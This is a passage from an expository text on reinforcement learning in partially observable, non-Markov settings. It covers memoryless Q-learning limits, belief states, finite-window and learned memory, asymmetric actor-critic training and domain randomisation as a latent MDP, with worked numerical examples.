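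If the state also includes the machine's previous condition, the learned policy repairs the machine only when it was already broken one step earlier, and the cost falls to about 1.59. Waiting helps because a machine that has just broken down must have met the disturbance one step ago, so an immediate repair has a 60% chance of failing. The extra step of memory lowers the cost by only about 4% here, but in the alternating example it raises the return from almost nothing to 10. The theorem covers both cases because it describes what the learner converges to, without guaranteeing that the resulting policy is good.

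### Why the limit depends on exploration

For POMDPs, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, had already derived the limit of memoryless Q-learning under a fixed exploration policy $\pi$. Their formula shows where the averages come from. The average reward, for instance, is

$$r^*(o,a) = \sum_s P^\pi(s\mid o,a)\,R(s,a)$$

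where $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in the hidden state $s$. The weight $P^\pi(s\mid o,a)$ is the long-run share of hidden state $s$ among the steps on which the agent saw $o$ and took $a$. As with the dry and icy floors, this weight depends on the mix of data. In the alternating example, the weight on "the previous action was A" is exactly the probability with which exploration picks A.

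In an MDP, the exploration policy does not affect what the learner converges to, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues point out that no algorithm for POMDPs can keep this advantage.

### The error before convergence

Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, isolate the effect of the missing information on each update. For the pair that the agent has just visited, they write the Q-learning step as

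$$Q_{n+1}(s,a) = Q_n(s,a) + \alpha_n\,\big[F_n + \zeta_n + M_{n+1}\big]$$

The term $F_n$ is the expected update in the auxiliary MDP, and $M_{n+1}$ is random noise that averages to zero whatever the history. The term $\zeta_n$ is the offset that arises because the state is not Markov. It equals the expected target of the update given the full history, minus the expected target given only the state and action.

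When the agent in the alternating example plays B, the expected reward given its state is 0.7. The actual reward is always 1 if its previous action was A and 0 if it was B, giving offsets of +0.3 and −0.7. These cases occur 70% and 30% of the time, so the average offset is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The offsets also average to zero in general, which is why Chandak and colleagues also find that Q-learning converges to the values of the auxiliary MDP.

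The offset can still distort the estimates before they converge. If a hidden condition such as an icy floor lasts for many steps, the offset can keep the same sign throughout and push the estimates steadily in one direction. Chandak and colleagues bound the error after a finite number of steps by the sum of three terms: the remaining initial error, the ordinary noise and the accumulated offset. The first two are the same as for a Markov process. They have no good probability bound for the accumulated offset, and they consider one unlikely without further assumptions about how quickly the influence of past states fades. The estimates may therefore stay far from their limit for a long time.

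They also bound how far the limit can be from the optimal values for an agent that uses its full history. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference, over all histories and all events, between the probability that the history gives to an event at the next observation and the probability that the state and action alone give to it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap in values is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

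At $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $100\varepsilon$. Values cannot exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.1, which means the state is already nearly Markov. In the alternating example, if the observation includes the reward, $\varepsilon$ is 0.7 and the bound is 70. The largest actual gap is 3.4, because playing A after B is worth 10 to an agent with memory and Q-learning's estimate for A is 6.6.

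Chandak and colleagues conclude that a designer should look for a state that predicts the next observation almost as well as the full history. They trained a network to produce such a state and passed it to a *deep Q-network*, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network in place of the table. This agent learned three simulated tasks on which a deep Q-network with only the raw observations made little progress. The comparison uses a single run per task, so it is weak evidence about the size of the benefit.

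### When a formula replaces the table

Most problems have too many states for a table. The simplest alternative is *linear function approximation*, which estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of chosen features, such as a robot's speed and tilt. The learner adjusts the weights. Kara extends the earlier results to this setting.

When TD learning estimates the value of a fixed policy, it converges if the process is ergodic and satisfies a *mixing* condition, which requires the influence of the past to fade fast enough. It converges to the same values as if the data had come from the auxiliary MDP. If we apply the Bellman equation of the auxiliary MDP to these values and then take the closest function that the features can express, we get the same values back. The learner therefore makes two approximations, averaging over the hidden conditions and then fitting the result with a limited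 set of features.

Q-learning with linear features does not converge in general. The cause is not specific to hidden states, since the method can also fail in an ordinary MDP. Its data come from the exploration policy, while its updates assume greedy actions, and the two may visit different situations. Kara lists three special cases in which convergence holds:

- The features can represent the rewards and transitions of the auxiliary MDP exactly.
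- The exploration policy covers the features well enough relative to the greedy policy. Formally, the covariance of the features under exploration must exceed their discounted covariance under the greedy policy.
- Each feature indicates one cell of a grid over states and actions, which turns the method back into tabular Q-learning on the cells.

These results do not cover deep neural networks, which most current applications use. With those networks, the learner plausibly approximates the auxiliary MDP, but there is no proof that it converges there.

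### How good a memoryless policy can be

Even a perfect search over memoryless policies may not find a good one. Singh and colleagues show this with a version of the alternating example in which a switch earns $R$ and a repeat earns $-R$. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the best deterministic memoryless policy earns 1 on the first step and −1 on every later step, for a return of −8. Choosing actions by a fair coin flip gives an expected return of 0. An agent that alternates loses 1 on the first step at worst and earns 1 on every later step, for a return of at least 8. An agent that sees the hidden state can earn a return of 10.

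Singh and colleagues conclude from this problem that the best memoryless policy may have to be random, whereas an MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. They also conclude that a random policy can be arbitrarily better than every deterministic one and still be arbitrarily worse than the optimal policy for an agent that sees the state. These differences are absolute, and they grow without limit as $R$ grows. Multiplying all rewards by a constant does not make a problem harder in practice, so it matters more that hiding a single yes-or-no variable can reduce the best expected return from 10 to 0.

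They also show that "the best memoryless policy" can be ambiguous. In an MDP, a single policy maximises the value of every state. But in another of their examples, making one action more likely raises the value of one observation and lowers that of another. A designer then has to decide how to weight the observations before any policy is best.

Littman also proved that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, a result cited in *Learning Policies with External Memory*. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. NP-hardness describes the worst case, though, and the paper adds that memoryless policies can do fairly well in many partially observable problems. Q-learning often performs poorly in such problems, but Loch and Singh obtained good results with Sarsa($\lambda$), a related method that relies more on the rewards the agent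 receives and less on its own estimates of future reward.

### When Q-learning still finds the optimal values

Q-learning can succeed without the Markov property. In *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, Majeed and Hutter (2018) consider a learner that maps each history to one of finitely many states. They require any two histories mapped to the same state to have the same optimal value for each action. The probabilities of the next state and reward may still depend on the whole history. If the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair and rewards are bounded, Q-learning then converges to the optimal values of the original problem.

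One of their examples has four observations, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a learner that sees only the second digit. From 10, the reward is 0 and the next digit is always 1. From 00, the next digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The digit 0 is therefore not a Markov state. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the learner's two states have optimal values of about 4.74 for the digit 0 and 5.26 for the digit 1. The two routes to the value of 4.74 are

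$$\text{from } 10:\; 0 + 0.9 \times 5.26 \approx 4.74, \qquad \text{from } 00:\; 0.24 + 0.9 \times \frac{4.74 + 5.26}{2} \approx 4.74$$

The reward of 0.24 from 00 exactly makes up for the worse prospects. In their experiments, Q-learning converged to the correct values.

The proof works because the expected update moves the estimates towards the same fixed point whatever the history. The exploration policy no longer affects the limit, since an average of equal values is the same under any weights. The alternating example violates the condition because after A, playing B is worth 10 and playing A is worth 9, while after B the values are reversed. Majeed and Hutter attribute the negative results of Singh and colleagues to the same violation.

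Majeed and Hutter call their condition necessary as well as sufficient for convergence, while Kara and Yüksel prove convergence without it. The two results are compatible because they concern convergence to different targets. Majeed and Hutter require the estimates to reach the optimal values for full histories, which is impossible if one table entry has to stand for several different values. Kara and Yüksel prove only that the estimates reach some fixed limit.

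A designer usually cannot check the condition, because it depends on the optimal values, which the agent has yet to learn. The rewards in the example were chosen to make those values match, and nothing ensures that they will match in a real system.

Approximate agreement is more realistic. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, restates a result by Hutter for states that group histories with nearly equal optimal values. The auxiliary MDP depends on the agent's behaviour, but any policy that is optimal in that MDP loses at most $\varepsilon$ in the original problem if the values in each group agree to within $(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon/3$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and with rewards between 0 and 1, the values must agree to within 1/300 to guarantee a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 10. With two actions, the corresponding bound on the number of states is 9 million, however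 many histories there are.

Continuous states are often divided into a fine grid. The grid breaks the Markov property, but two positions in the same cell have similar values if costs and dynamics change smoothly. For such problems, Kara and Yüksel give a bound on the loss that is proportional to the size of the largest cell.

### When TD and Monte Carlo estimates disagree

The same averaging affects estimates of a fixed policy's value, but TD and Monte Carlo methods average different things. Suppose the agent in the alternating example keeps playing A with probability 0.7 and wants to know what each action is worth under this policy. The policy earns 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 per step on average, so its value is 4.2. The estimates for the two actions are:

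| Method | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 4.08 | 4.48 |
| Monte Carlo | 3.97 | 4.73 |

For action A, TD adds the average reward of 0.3 to the discounted value of the next observation, 0.9 × 4.2. That value is based on an expected reward of 0.42 on the next step. But after an A, only B earns a reward, and B has probability 0.3, so the expected reward is 0.3 and TD overestimates the return. Monte Carlo estimation includes this lower reward because it averages complete returns. After a B, the expected next reward is 0.7, so TD underestimates the return.

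Allen and colleagues describe the general difference. TD first averages the hidden states into a single model, which they call the *effective MDP*, and then computes values as if that model were correct. Monte Carlo estimation averages the true values of the hidden states:

$$V(o) = \sum_s \Pr(s\mid o)\,V(s)$$

Monte Carlo estimates are therefore correct averages for the policy that produced the data, but they do not remove the hidden state. In the example, they also rank B above A, so an agent acting greedily on them would play B forever.

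This disagreement can warn an agent that its state is not Markov. Allen and colleagues define the *lambda discrepancy* as the difference between two value estimates that use different settings of $\lambda$, which ranges from 0 (one-step TD) to 1 (Monte Carlo). In the example, the difference between the estimates at 0 and 1 is about 0.11 for A and 0.25 for B. Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero in every MDP and almost always non-zero in a broad class of POMDPs. An agent can compute it from its own value estimates, without knowing what the hidden states are or how many exist.

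The discrepancy can also help an agent learn what to remember. In one of Allen and colleagues' test problems, an agent sees a colour on its first square, walks down a corridor of identical-looking squares and must turn up or down at the end, depending on the colour. In the effective MDP, turning up reaches the goal half the time. In the real problem, it always succeeds after one colour and always fails after the other. An agent that remembers the colour can tell which case it is in. Allen and colleagues found in small problems that adjusting a memory to reduce the discrepancy helps the agent learn what to store.

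For larger problems, the agent used a *recurrent* network, which carries information from one step to the next. It learned two value estimates with different settings of $\lambda$, and training penalised the difference between them. This agent often did significantly better than a recurrent agent with a single value estimate, and never did worse. Since both agents had memory, the result suggests that the penalty helps the network use its memory well.

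The discrepancy can be zero even when the observations are not Markov. If the agent in the alternating example chooses actions by flipping a fair coin, TD and Monte Carlo both give exactly 5 for each action, although the previous action still determines the reward. Any biased coin produces a discrepancy, so a designer who relies on this measure should compute it under more than one exploration policy.

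## How far does memory repair the problem?

One step of memory is enough in the alternating example because the observation leaves out only the previous action. Most hidden conditions are harder to recover. For example, a robot that cannot see whether a floor is icy has to infer it from many small signs. The exact way to combine these signs is to compute the belief, which is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history.

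### The belief as a Markov state

Suppose a floor is either dry or icy for a whole episode, with equal probability. At each step, a sensor reads "grip" or "slip". It reads "grip" with probability 0.8 on a dry floor and 0.2 on ice, regardless of earlier readings, so each "grip" multiplies the odds of a dry floor by 4. The odds start at 1 to 1. After three "grip" readings they are 64 to 1, a probability of 64/65, or about 0.985. A "slip" at the fourth step would lower them to 16 to 1.

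The general rule also allows the hidden state to change. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, give it in the following form. If the agent has belief $b$, takes action $a$ and then sees $o$, its new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s b(s)\,P(s', o\mid s,a)}{\sum_{s''}\sum_s b(s)\,P(s'', o\mid s,a)}$$

The numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways to arrive in $s'$ and see $o$. Dividing by the denominator, which is the total probability of seeing $o$, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

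The formula also shows why the belief is a Markov state. The denominator gives the probability of each observation from $b$ and $a$ alone, and $b$, $a$ and $o$ together determine the next belief. The belief is thus the state of a fully observed MDP, the *belief MDP*, in which the reward for an action is its average reward over the hidden states. Kara and Yüksel's *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* describes it as a standard result that an optimal policy needs only the belief in finite-horizon problems and in a large class of discounted ones.

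An agent that acts on its belief still averages over the hidden conditions, but with weights based on more evidence. The long step's chance of success on an unseen floor rises from 0.55 at the start of the episode to about 0.89 after three "grip" readings.

### The cost of an exact solution

The belief can take infinitely many values, even with two hidden states, and an optimal policy has to assign an action to each value that can occur. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. The same planning problem for an ordinary MDP takes only polynomial time. They also showed that, most likely, no efficient program can carry out an optimal policy step by step, even after unlimited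 planning in advance.

That result concerns finite horizons. Over infinite horizons, it matters whether the rewards are discounted. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, everything after the first 44 steps adds less than 0.1 to the return, so a planner can ignore it and still get within 0.1 of the optimal value. Fijalkow and colleagues note that this method can approximate discounted values to any precision, but that the scale of the problem makes it difficult. With 10 observations and 4 actions, there are about $10^{70}$ histories of 44 steps.

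Without discounting, even approximation is impossible in general. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) shows this for problems such as maximising the probability of ever reaching a goal. Even if we know that this maximum is either above 2/3 or below 1/3, no algorithm can determine which is true for every POMDP. With discounting, approximation is possible, but whether some policy's return exceeds a given number is still undecidable.

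These are worst-case results, and the problem is easier when the hidden conditions stay fixed. Fijalkow and colleagues call a POMDP *posterior-deterministic* if the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. One example is the task of a robot that observes everything except the floor type, which never changes. Once the robot has identified the floor type, it cannot lose track of it. They prove that, for this class, an algorithm can approximate the maximum probability of reaching a goal to any precision.

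The hardness results assume that the planner knows all the probabilities. A learner also has to discover them, and Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) note in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* that this can take exponentially many samples, even with unlimited computing power. For example, a lock that opens only after the right sequence of 10 presses on 4 buttons, with no feedback along the way, has $4^{10}$ possible sequences, about a million.

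### Finite windows and filter stability

A simpler approach is to treat a *finite window*, the last few observations and actions, as the state. Kara and Yüksel point out that this does not require a model of the environment, whereas the belief update does. But the number of possible windows grows exponentially with window length. With 10 possible observations and 4 possible actions, each additional step multiplies that number by 40, so there are $40^5$, or about 102 million, possible five-step windows.

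To measure what a window loses, Kara starts from a state that loses nothing, which consists of the belief from $N$ steps ago and all observations and actions since then. The window is the same state with the old belief removed. An agent that uses only the window in effect replaces the old belief with some fixed distribution $\pi$. The error at time $t$ is

$$L_t = \max\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,P^{\mu_t}(s_{t+N}\mid \text{window}) - P^{\pi}(s_{t+N}\mid \text{window})\,\big\|$$

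Here $\mu_t$ is the correct belief at the start of the window, and the maximum is over the policies that could have produced the data. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, which is at most 2. If costs lie between 0 and $c_{\max}$ and there are finitely many observations, the policy that Q-learning finds on windows loses at most

$$\frac{2c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t L_t$$

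compared with the best policy that uses the full history. With $c_{\max}=1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same $L$ at every step, this is $200L$. The total cost cannot exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if $L$ is below 0.05.

Whether $L$ shrinks as the window grows depends on *filter stability*, the property that old information loses its influence on the belief. The filter is stable if two observers who start with different beliefs about the floor eventually come to agree as they see the same readings.

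Kara and Yüksel's tutorial gives a condition under which the expected distance between the two beliefs shrinks at every step by at least a fixed factor:

$$(1-\delta_T)(2-\delta_Q)$$

The number $\delta_T$ measures how much the next states overlap when we start from two different hidden states, and $\delta_Q$ measures the same for their observations. Both range from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions). Suppose the floor now changes between dry and icy with probability 0.3 at each step. Then $\delta_T = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$, and for the sensor $\delta_Q = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$. The factor is 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64. With a window of 14 steps, $L$ is at most $2 \times 0.64^{14}$, or about 0.004, and the loss is at most about 0.8. If the robot has two actions, there are 268 million possible windows of this length.

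The bound is loose for informative sensors because it must allow for a surprising reading that temporarily moves two beliefs further apart. On a fixed floor, two observers who put the probability of "dry" at 0.1 and 0.2 move to 0.31 and 0.5 after one "grip" reading. The factor for a fixed floor is 1.6, so this condition guarantees nothing, but a short window still works well there. The majority of five readings indicates the wrong floor in 5.8% of cases, and the majority of nine in 2.0%.

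Another condition covers such cases: if the observation probabilities differ enough to distinguish every distribution over hidden states, the observers' forecasts of the hidden state merge, although the theorem doesn't establish how fast. Both conditions require the mistaken observer to give some probability to every state that is really possible. An observer who starts out certain that the floor is not icy will never conclude that it is, whatever the sensor reads.

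Kara and Yüksel's *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) made explicit the link between filter stability and the loss from using a finite window. A companion paper, *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021), applied that link to learned policies. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) shows that the error falls exponentially as the window gets longer, for every discount factor and under weaker conditions than before.

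### How much data a longer window needs

Jordan and Kamgarpour's algorithm learns a table of window transitions directly. The agent acts at random for $T$ steps and counts how often each window and action led to each next window. It then computes the best policy for the resulting MDP, whose states are the windows. They assume that every hidden state can follow every other with probability at least $\alpha$, and that every observation has probability at least $\beta$ in every hidden state. With $S$ hidden states, windows of $m$ observations and rewards between −1 and 1, the loss is at most

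$$\frac{3\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4(1-\rho)^{m-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \rho = S\alpha\beta$$

The first term comes from estimating the transition probabilities to within $\varepsilon$. Halving it takes about four times as much data, as in an ordinary MDP, whereas earlier analyses of window methods implied sixteen times. The second term comes from ignoring history outside the window, and only a longer window reduces it. But a longer window requires more data, which grow as $(A/\beta)^{2m}$, where $A$ is the number of actions.

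The proof shows how memory weakens the influence of the training data. The counts for a window average over all the longer histories that end in it, with weights that depend on how the agent collected the data. Under filter stability, all these histories lead to nearly the same forecast, so the weights hardly matter. A memoryless learner averages over histories that can lead to different forecasts, so its estimates can still depend on the weights.

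Jordan and Kamgarpour call a filter stable if the gap between beliefs shrinks at every step, whatever the agent observes. This definition is too strict, because a surprising observation can widen the gap even under their assumptions. The exponential bound requires only a weaker condition. In their test problem, it is enough for the starting belief's remaining influence after $n$ steps to be at most $(1-\alpha)^n$, which follows from their first assumption.

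The test problem, *Probe*, has a hidden state with two values, which stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.95. The agent can guess the value, for a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. It can also probe, which earns nothing but makes the next observation correct with probability 0.975. After a guess, that probability is only 0.525. (The paper makes the reward depend on the current observation instead of the hidden state. An agent could then earn 1 at every step by copying what it sees, which does not fit the policy that the paper describes as optimal.)

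With a short window, that policy is to probe once, repeat the indicated guess for as long as the window allows and then probe again. The first guess after a probe earns 0.95 on average, and each later guess earns 10% less than the one before, because the state may have changed. If we ignore all evidence except the latest probe, the average reward per step is:

| Guesses after each probe | Average reward per step |
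|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.602 |
| 3 | 0.644 |
| 4 | 0.653 |
| 5 | 0.648 |

Remembering the probe's result for longer helps at first, but after four guesses it is so out of date that the agent should probe again.

Jordan and Kamgarpour ran their algorithm ten times with each window length from 1 to 5. The optimal value rose with window length, and given enough data, the learned policies approached the optimum for their window. These values are for the MDP whose states are windows, so the experiment does not directly measure the return in the original problem.

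The experiment also shows how loose the guarantee is. In Probe, $\rho$ is only 0.0025, and the theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least $2(1-\rho)^{m-1}$, which is 1.98 at $m = 5$. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so an error bound this large rules out nothing. The bound would not fall below 1 until the window held 278 observations, and each extra step multiplies the required data by $(3/0.025)^2 = 14{,}400$. The theory explains why short windows can work, but it is of little use for choosing their length.

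### Learned memory

Most applications replace the table with a neural network, which can treat similar histories alike and so does not need to be trained on every one. The simplest way to give the network memory is *frame stacking*, which feeds it the last few observations together. This works well when recent observations reveal the missing information, such as the velocities in Pong and in Mysore's CartPole experiment.

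A recurrent network instead carries a list of numbers $m_t$ from step to step and updates it with each new observation:

$$m_t = f(m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The belief update has the same form as a recurrent network's update, so a large enough recurrent network can in principle learn to track the belief, or the part of it that affects the reward. In the tiger puzzle, the network only needs to track a single running count.

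Learning such an update is harder than representing it. For a network to learn to use an early observation, training has to pass an error signal back through every step since that observation. If each step shrinks the signal by 10%, only about 0.5% of it is left after 50 steps. *Gated* networks, such as the long short-term memory (LSTM), reduce this problem by letting some of the stored numbers pass through each step almost unchanged.

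A *transformer* keeps a window of past steps in its input and computes how much weight to give each one, a process called *attention*. It can access an observation from 500 steps ago as directly as the last one, if both are still in the window. In the standard design, the number of comparisons between steps grows with the square of the window's length, from 10,000 for 100 steps to a million for 1,000. Anything that has left the window is lost, as with frame stacking.

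A recurrent network is not always better than a stack of frames. When Hausknecht and Stone gave both the same length of history on Atari games, recurrence brought no systematic advantage in learning to play. But the recurrent agent lost less of its score when the observations got worse after training, with the screen sometimes going blank during testing. In 2022, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov found that a plain recurrent agent could often match or beat more specialised methods for POMDPs if its designers chose the architecture and settings carefully. A recurrent agent's poor results may therefore be due to its tuning rather than a limit of recurrent memory.

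The theory covers little of this. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave function approximation to future work, and Kara treats only linear features. For a fixed policy that acts on a window, he bounds the error in its estimated value by two terms. One is the filter-stability term, and the other is

$$\lambda\left(1 + \frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}}}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the smallest error possible with the $d$ features, and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how much the training data vary in the direction where they vary least. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 10 features and $\sigma_{\min} = 0.01$, the factor in brackets is about 350. Adding features to describe a longer history may reduce $\lambda$, but it also raises $d$ and can lower $\sigma_{\min}$ if some of the new features rarely vary in training.

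### Training with access to the hidden state

Training in a simulator can use the hidden state even if the final policy cannot. Many algorithms train two networks together: an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates values that help evaluate the actor's choices. Only the actor is needed after training, so in an *asymmetric* actor-critic method the critic receives the hidden state while the actor receives only the observations.

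A critic that observes the hidden conditions makes the actor's training signal less noisy. Suppose returns average 9 on dry floors and 3 on icy ones, and both floors are equally common. A critic that cannot observe the floor predicts 6 at the start of every episode, so good and bad actions alike look about 3 points better than expected on dry floors and 3 points worse on ice. A critic that observes the floor removes this error, so the training signal reflects the actions more closely.

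However, a critic that receives only the hidden state can train the actor to choose the wrong actions. In Probe, the hidden state changes with the same probabilities whatever the agent does. Such a critic predicts the same future value after a probe as after a guess, so in one-step updates a probe gets credit only for its immediate reward of 0. Any guess with slight evidence behind it gets more credit on average, and the actor learns not to probe. The critic needs the agent's history as well as the hidden state, because the value of a situation depends on how much the agent knows about it.

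The same problem affects a related method in which a *teacher* policy that sees the hidden state learns first, and a *student* then learns to copy its actions from observations alone. The teacher doesn't need to probe, so a student that only imitates it will never probe either and will have to guess the hidden state from almost no evidence.

### What memory cannot recover

Memory helps only if the history contains evidence about the hidden condition. If the sensor read "grip" with probability 0.8 on both floors, each reading would multiply the odds by 1, leaving the agent's belief unchanged. However long the history, the agent would still average over the two floors with the weights of the training distribution.

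Even when evidence is available, obtaining it can reduce the agent's reward. An agent that saw the hidden state in Probe would earn 1 at every step. The best cycle in the table earns 0.653 per step, partly because the agent spends one step in five probing and partly because the result goes out of date. More memory cannot recover this loss. If the state changed with probability 0.3 instead of 0.05, the second guess after a probe would earn only 0.38, and the agent would do best to probe every other step.

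A longer memory also makes overfitting more likely. Each additional step adds mostly irrelevant inputs, and with a fixed amount of data, some of them will appear to predict the reward by chance. This may be why the policies that Shi and colleagues learned from diabetes records did slightly worse when the state included eight hours of data than when it included four, although six patients are too few to confirm it.

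## What problem does an agent solve when it trains on many simulators?

Developers can rarely measure a real machine's friction, masses and delays exactly, so a policy trained in a single simulator may depend on wrong values. The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, which trains one policy on many versions of the simulator. But the agent does not observe which version it is in, so the method creates a hidden parameter even if each simulator on its own is an MDP.

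### Domain randomisation as an algorithm

The algorithm has four steps:

1. The developer chooses which parameters to vary, such as masses, friction and motor delay, and a range and distribution for each.
2. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a value for every parameter and keeps it until the episode ends.
3. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average return over these episodes.
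4. The developer puts the policy on the real machine without further training.

Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, write the objective as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is one setting of the simulator's parameters, $p$ is the training distribution over settings, and $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under that setting. The only change from ordinary reinforcement learning is the outer average over $\xi$. If ten simulators are equally likely, a policy with an expected return of 10 in nine of them and 0 in the tenth averages 9, so it scores higher than a policy with an expected return of 8.5 in all ten.

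The idea of training on many simulators is older than deep learning. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and actuators, in what Muratore and colleagues consider arguably the first transfer of a controller from simulation to a real robot. Two years later, Jakobi hypothesised that controllers evolved to work reliably in a noisy enough simulation will also work in reality, however inaccurate the simulation is. Tobin and colleagues coined the name "domain randomisation" in 2017, when they randomised lighting, textures and camera positions to train an object detector. Recent methods differ from the early ones mainly by varying the simulator's parameters directly.

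Drawing the parameters once per episode is the most common choice, although Muratore and colleagues point out that it has no rigorous theoretical justification. Drawing them at every step would make the returns much more variable and can break the simulation. For example, if the cubes in a stack kept changing size, neighbouring cubes would separate or overlap.

How often the simulator redraws the friction also affects the Markov property. If it drew the friction independently at every step, past steps would contain no information about the next draw, and the agent would face an ordinary MDP with averaged transition probabilities. If the friction stays the same for a whole episode, every slip is evidence about all later steps, and an agent with memory can use it.

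### The latent MDP

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes this situation as a *latent MDP*, which is a set of MDPs with the same states and actions, together with a distribution over the set. At the start of each episode, one MDP is drawn from this distribution. The agent interacts with that MDP for the whole episode without knowing which one it is.

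A latent MDP is a POMDP whose hidden part, the identity of the simulator, never changes within an episode. Each simulator on its own has an optimal memoryless policy, but the best policy for the whole set depends in general on the history. The agent's belief is now a distribution over simulators, and each step changes it according to

$$b_{t+1}(\xi) \propto b_t(\xi)\,P_\xi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

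If the starting state reveals nothing about the simulator, the agent begins each episode with the training distribution as its belief about which simulator it is in. An agent with memory then gives more weight to simulators that better predict what it has seen.

One natural strategy is for the agent to visit the states where the simulators differ most, work out which simulator it is in, and then follow the best policy for that simulator. The policy with the highest average return may do something else, and Chen and colleagues do not know in detail what it does. They bound the sim-to-real gap by constructing a simpler policy and showing that the policy with the highest average return cannot be much worse. If the simulators are clearly distinct, the simpler policy identifies the simulator first. If some may be too alike to tell apart, the simpler policy is a learning algorithm that explores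 while keeping its total loss small. Chen and colleagues stress that the bounds require both randomisation and memory. A policy may never train on conditions like the real ones unless the simulators are randomised, and it needs memory to work out which conditions it is in.

### Two systems that no memoryless linear rule can stabilise

A small example from control theory shows what memory adds. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, consider the system

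$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t, \qquad a = 1.1 \text{ or } -1.1$$

where $x_t$ is a deviation that the controller should bring to zero and $u_t$ is its action. Without control, the deviation grows by 10% per step in both systems. It keeps its sign if $a = 1.1$ and changes sign at every step if $a = -1.1$.

A memoryless linear rule has the form $u_t = kx_t$, which gives $x_{t+1} = (a+k)x_t$. The deviation shrinks only if $a+k$ is between −1 and 1, so $k$ must be between −2.1 and −0.1 for the first system and between 0.1 and 2.1 for the second. No single $k$ works for both.

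A memoryless learner again fits an average. If it encounters both systems equally often at every value of $x$, its data look as if the sign of $a$ were random at each step. With $u_t = kx_t$, the mean square of $x$ would then grow by a factor of $1.21 + k^2$ per step, so $k = 0$ would appear best. The learner would do nothing, and the deviation would grow in either system.

The rule $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which uses one step of memory, stabilises both systems. To check this, we substitute it into the system and look for solutions of the form $x_t = z^t$:

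$$z^2 - az + 0.21 = 0, \qquad z = \frac{a \pm \sqrt{a^2 - 0.84}}{2}$$

Since $a^2 = 1.21$ in both cases, the roots are 0.854 and 0.246 for $a = 1.1$, and −0.854 and −0.246 for $a = -1.1$. All four have magnitude less than 1, so the deviation shrinks toward zero, eventually by about 15% per step. The rule works because $a x_t$ tends to have the same sign as $x_{t-1}$ in both systems, so subtracting a fraction of $x_{t-1}$ reduces the next deviation.

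This rule never computes $a$. A different policy could do nothing on the first step, compute $a = x_1/x_0$, and then cancel the deviation with $u_t = -a x_t$. The table compares the two policies from a starting deviation of 10.

| Step | Fixed rule, $a = 1.1$ | Fixed rule, $a = -1.1$ | Infer and cancel, $a = 1.1$ | Infer and cancel, $a = -1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | −11 | 11 | −11 |
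| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.7 | −8.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.4 | −6.4 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed rule is *robust*, meaning it performs acceptably in both systems without telling them apart. The second policy is *adaptive*, because it changes its behaviour once it has identified the system.

The difference remains if a random disturbance with variance 1 hits the system at every step. Under the fixed rule, the mean square of $x$ settles at about 6.0. The best coefficient for a rule of this form, about −0.52, lowers the mean square to 2.9. A controller that knows $a$ and cancels it exactly lowers the mean square to 1.

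But disturbances also make inference riskier. If the first deviation is only 0.5, the next one has the misleading sign about 29% of the time. A controller that then acts on the wrong value of $a$ more than doubles the deviation. It is safer to cancel only the average of $a$ over both possibilities, weighted by the current belief. At even odds, this average is zero and the controller does nothing. As evidence builds up, the average approaches 1.1 or −1.1.

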